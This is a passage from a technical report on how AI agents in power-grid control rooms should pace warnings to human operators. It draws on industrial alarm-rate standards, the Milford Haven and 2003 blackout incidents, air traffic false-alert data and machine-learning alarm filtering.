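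The module's design makes these concerns serious. The module stores a model of each operator and produces a figure called "cognitive performance", which a manager could easily use to compare staff or decide promotions. It is also meant to work without the operator's active involvement, so operators may not notice when it changes the AI's behaviour. An attention budget describes individual operators much less accurately, but it needs no personal data.

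Privacy also affects whether the measurements work. Operators who fear that a bad reading will harm their careers may refuse to wear the sensor, and those who agree may not be typical. A company could reduce the risk by processing the data locally, deleting it after each shift and keeping it away from managers. It could also let operators themselves report when they are busy. Reporting would take a little attention, but operators would know what information the system had about them.

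### Rules for critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act and its Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence provide ways to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider both too general and conclude that critical systems need more specialised rules. In their framework, a regulatory officer checks whether the final decision meets a set of trust indicators.

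Such a check could work for a plan that an operator prepares a day ahead. In an emergency, nobody would have time to wait for an officer's approval, so the regulator would have to approve the agent and its warning system beforehand and review their decisions afterwards.

Approval in advance would require minimum standards. The 2021 results showed that a hit rate depends heavily on which lead times are counted. A regulator that required a hit rate of 90% would also have to specify the lead time and limit false alarms. The right values depend on how much time operators need and how many false alarms they will tolerate, and trials like the one at TenneT have not yet measured either.

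## Alarm records from working control rooms

Nobody has yet measured how many warnings an agent can send before its operator starts ignoring them. Ordinary control-room alarms have a much longer record. They go off when a device such as a circuit breaker changes state or a measurement crosses a preset limit. Operators supervising an agent would still receive these alarms, so the agent's warnings would compete with them for attention.

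### The alarm-rate guidance

The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reproduce its ratings for the average number of alarms that one operator receives in steady operation:

| Alarms per ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable |
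| 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding |
| Over 10 | Very likely unacceptable |

The original guide had no rating for 2 to 5, so Reising and Montgomery's team added one. The guide separately rates the first ten minutes after a major upset. Fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will very likely make the operator abandon the alarm system.

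Two later standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, are aligned with EEMUA 191, according to PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, draws on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA to define an alarm flood as a period with more alarms than the operator can manage. Typically, a flood starts when the rate rises above ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical targets of less than 1% of the time in flood and about 80% low-priority, 15% medium-priority and 5% high-priority alarms. Its target average rate of one to two alarms per ten minutes is looser than EEMUA's strictest level.

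#### Where the figures come from

*Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) describes the survey of chemical and power plants that led to the guidance. The survey was done for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator. Reising and Montgomery put the average rate in that survey at about five alarms per ten minutes. The EEMUA target was therefore about a fifth of the usual rate, and many people in the industry doubted it was realistic.

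The limit of ten alarms after an upset later received some experimental support. Reising and two other colleagues studied videos of operators handling upsets in realistic simulators and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier research had suggested that work should fill no more than 80% of a person's time, which gives

49 / 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds per alarm

or just under ten alarms in ten minutes. This calculation does not explain the limit for steady operation, since one alarm every ten minutes would take up only 8% of the operator's time. That limit has to rest on a judgement about how much interruption people should tolerate alongside their other work.

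### Measured rates

Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77, and about a third met the target of less than one. But 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms, and only two never exceeded 20. Those two may have had no serious upset during the study.

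The averages include upsets, which makes them too high as estimates of steady operation. But the companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

A low average alarm rate does not guarantee that operators will respond. Explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, of which there were 300 to 400 a day. That is only two to three every ten minutes, about the same as the average console in Reising and Montgomery's study. The operators probably ignored alarms more because few required action than because there were many. Besides a low rate, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm have a defined response and that the operator have enough time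 to carry it out. An alarm in the 2021 L2RPN competition would not meet the requirement for a defined response, because it named only a region of the grid.

#### Grid control rooms

Grid operators' computers record far more alarms than these. CSIRO's *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* (2023) covers a month of data from AEMO, which runs the electricity system in eastern and southern Australia. AEMO's system recorded 22 million alarms that month, or about 500 a minute, with spikes of up to 3,500 a minute. About 77% were "chattering", meaning the same alarm appeared more than six times in a minute, usually because a signal was flickering on and off.

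AEMO's operators saw only some of these records. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, reported 8.8 million records in a later two-month sample, most of them messages about communications and computer systems. AEMO's software also filters out low-priority records before they reach the screen. Neither report gives how many records remained after filtering, so nobody can use these data to check the control room against EEMUA 191. A fair comparison would need a count of the alarms each operator had to acknowledge.

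### Milford Haven: too many alarms

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators shut most of them down but kept one running. According to HSE's accident report, a vessel's outlet valve was closed although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel until it was full, then passed through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, where a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

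The staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion, and in the last 11 minutes the two operators received 275. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the EEMUA limit for an upset. At 49 seconds per alarm, they would have needed almost two hours between them to deal with all 275.

Alarm priorities gave the operators little help. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that most of the plant's 2,040 alarms were high priority, although many were only informational. The operators therefore missed information that could have prevented the explosion. The control-room displays also lacked an overview of the process, so even with fewer alarms the operators might have struggled to see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

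A score based only on timing would have missed this problem. The 2021 competition gave credit for the best alarm between 15 and 55 minutes before a failure, and after hours of continuous alarms, some would almost certainly have fallen within that window. The competition's attention budget would have exposed the flood because it allowed no more than three alarms in a row, but the 2023 competition had no such budget.

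Even the 2021 budget counts only the agent's own alarms. During a serious disturbance on a real grid, a single well-timed alarm from the agent would arrive among hundreds of ordinary ones. An evaluator could replay a recorded flood of alarms on the operator's screens and measure how long the operator takes to notice the agent's alarm.

### The 2003 blackout: no alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada left 50 million people without power. Much of the blame fell on FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio whose alarm software had stopped working without anyone in the control room realising it. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the afternoon:

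| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls while processing an alarm. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company calls about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of it. |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails. The stalled software moves to the backup server. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too. |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses a high-voltage line. No alarm sounds. |
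| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms remain frozen. |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more high-voltage lines disconnect. |
| 16:05 | The loss of another major line, Sammis–Star, sets off the uncontrolled cascade. |

The servers automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the operators. Most of the control system was still collecting correct data, but the operators saw no alarms and assumed the grid was fine. When other companies and their own field staff phoned to report trouble, the operators trusted their outdated information and discounted the reports. IT World Canada reports that the operators noticed the problem at 15:42, when the control-room lights flickered.

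NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American reliability body, concludes that if the operators had known their alarms had failed, they could have found the 15:05 line loss on displays that still worked. The report attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations rather than to the failure of the alarm processor. FirstEnergy, for example, did not routinely simulate the loss of further lines. The task force's simulation showed that after 15:05 the grid no longer met the N-1 rule and the operators needed to act.

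Working alarms would have given the operators time to act. The first line loss, at 15:05, came an hour before the cascade, and the next two came about 34 and 24 minutes before it. An alarm for the first loss would have left the most time to act, but it would have been slightly too early to count under the 2021 competition's rule.

#### Would a trust score have caught it?

A trust score would have penalised the missing warnings, but only after the blackout. Until then, an agent whose alarm module had crashed would have looked the same as one with nothing to report. In the 2021 competition, both would have received 100 points for every week the grid survived. The simulations also left out the servers and screens between the agent and the operator, where FirstEnergy's alarms failed.

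The less often a system sends warnings, the longer such a failure can go unnoticed. If warnings arrive independently at an average rate r, the probability of hearing nothing for a time t is

e^(−rt)

When alarms arrive every ten minutes on average, half an hour of silence has a probability of only 5%, so an attentive operator might become suspicious. The 2021 winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, so a silence would have to last almost five days to be as unlikely. Real alarms come in clusters, which makes silence even harder to interpret. An agent that rarely interrupts its operator therefore needs a separate signal to show that its warning system is working.

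FirstEnergy's system had no signal to alert its operators to an alarm failure, although the task force notes that alarm systems can be set up to provide one. Diagnostics at the 15:08 restart found every process running even though the alarms were frozen, so checking that processes are running is not enough. A better test would feed in an artificial fault at regular intervals and check that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. Evaluators could also switch off an agent's warning module during a trial and record how long the operator takes to notice.

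### Do false alerts make professionals stop responding?

The gas-plant operators ignored alarms, but air traffic controllers in the United States seem to have coped with a high share of false ones. Their radar software sends a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) uses recorded flight tracks to sort 495 of these alerts into true and false and to see what the controllers did.

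Across the air traffic control centres studied, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded to them more slowly. In many cases they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

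This evidence is reassuring because it comes from professionals doing their normal work, whereas most laboratory experiments used students. It is still limited, because the centres may have differed in traffic and procedures as well as in their share of false alerts.

The result probably depends on how easily controllers can check an alert. They watch the aircraft continuously and can often see at a glance whether two are converging. A grid operator can check whether a line is overloaded almost as easily, but not whether an agent is about to run out of remedies. The agents' warnings were also much less accurate. More than half of the conflict alerts were true, compared with roughly one in 17 of the 2021 winner's alarms. The study shows that professionals can tolerate many false warnings under good conditions, but it doesn't justify the L2RPN agents' error rates.

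### Sorting alarms by machine learning

If software could hide the useless alarms, operators would have more attention for the rest. CSIRO's 2023 project with AEMO and EPRI, an American power research institute, tested three methods on real alarm data:

- **Finding chattering alarms.** A neural network agreed with the rule of six repeats a minute in 89% of cases.
- **Finding spikes.** Another network found 214 of 285 minutes in which the alarm rate was unusually high, with one false detection.
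- **Forecasting the alarm rate.** A third network predicted the number of alarms in the next minute, with an average error of about 66.

The first two results are less impressive than they look because the networks learned to copy simple rules. The rule for chattering is right by definition, and labelling every alarm as chattering would already agree with it 77% of the time. The network took 145 seconds where the rule took 45 minutes on an ordinary computer, but 45 minutes for a month of data is fast enough for live use. An error rate of 11% would also mean more than two million wrong labels a month. If some of those led the software to hide real alarms, operators would again assume that conditions were normal because they saw no alarm.

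The forecast could warn an operator that a busy period is building, but a minute is too little time to prepare. CSIRO also notes that the method cannot predict random events, which include most sudden line losses.

#### From counting alarms to recognising incidents

Kelly's follow-up project addressed the more useful task of deciding whether an alarm belongs to a real incident. AEMO's operators and an automatic procedure labelled past alarms, and a neural network learned to predict the labels from each alarm's location, category, priority, equipment and status. The prototype also shows the operator the most similar past incident and whether the event was part of a planned outage.

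The network was about 93% accurate, which corresponds to 76 of the 82 test records. However, 66 of the 82 records did not belong to an incident, so a program that always answered "no incident" would have scored 80%. Kelly does not say how many of the six errors were misses and how many were false alarms. If all six were misses, the network found only 10 of the 16 incident records. Kelly acknowledges that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and the prototype was not in live use.

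A more robust finding from the labelling is that some major incidents caused no large spike in alarms, and the few important alarms were hard to find without close study. The number of alarms is therefore a poor guide to how serious an event is, and a filter that detects only spikes would miss some major incidents.

#### Asking questions about alarms

In *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), EPRI presented aLLarMa, a program that uses a language model to answer questions about alarms in plain English. Operators can ask it to find chattering alarms or voltage alarms, and a recent version suggests basic actions. EPRI says that keeping the alarm data separate from the language model eliminates invented answers, but the presentation includes no accuracy figures. An earlier prototype in Kelly's project gave broadly accurate answers on artificial data, but only to questions that its designers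 had prepared for.

A tool of this kind could speed up an investigation once the operator knows something is wrong. It would have been less useful at FirstEnergy, because the operators there believed the grid was in order and had no reason to ask.

### One alarm every ten minutes or 1.5 a day

Under EEMUA 191, the acceptable rate is about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The attention budget in the 2021 L2RPN competition recovers fast enough for 1.5 alarms a day. These limits count different kinds of alarm, so the 96-fold difference does not show how much stricter the second one is. Operators acknowledge an ordinary alarm and usually deal with it quickly, while an L2RPN alarm is a request to study a region of the grid and perhaps take control of it.

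Converting both limits into working time brings them much closer together:

| | Alarms a day | Time for each | Total a day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EEMUA 191** | 144 | 49 seconds | 118 minutes | 8% |
| **L2RPN 2021** | 1.5 | 35 minutes | 53 minutes | 4% |

The competition's limit is then only about twice as strict. The comparison is rough because the 49-second figure comes from plant upsets and the 35-minute figure is the organisers' assumption. Over short periods, the competition's limit is more lenient. An agent with a full budget can send three alarms within ten minutes. If the alarms concern separate problems, they require 105 minutes of study at once, compared with about eight minutes for ten ordinary alarms.

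Some grid alarms fall between these two kinds. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5*, used eye-tracking glasses to record AEMO operators during training. One operator spent 2.5 minutes investigating an alarm and 6.5 minutes on another task that combined an alarm with limits on the electricity market. Alarms arriving at the EEMUA rate would fill a quarter of the operator's time if each took 2.5 minutes, and 65% if each took 6.5 minutes. These timings come from only two tasks by one operator, but they suggest that a rate suited to a refinery may be too high for a grid control room when many alarms need investigation.

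#### Setting the budget from observation

A grid company could replace the competition's 1.5 alarms a day with a figure based on its own operators:

alarms a day = share of time available for them × 1,440 minutes / average study time

If the company allowed 10% of an operator's time and each study took 20 minutes, the limit would be about seven a day. If each study took an hour, it would be between two and three.

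To measure how long operators study a warning, researchers would have to record when each warning arrived, when the operator first looked at the right part of the grid and when the operator decided what to do. They would also need to know whether the warning was true and how many ordinary alarms the operator was handling at the time, because both could affect the result.

The other two settings need different measurements. Researchers could estimate how quickly attention recovers by comparing responses to a second warning one hour, four hours and 16 hours after the first. They could set the cap by increasing the number of warnings in a single hour until decisions became slower or worse.

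The study times would be the easiest to collect. The agent could run alongside the control room without controlling anything, and send its warnings to the operators to assess. At 1.5 warnings a day, the operators at one control desk would study 100 warnings in a little over two months.
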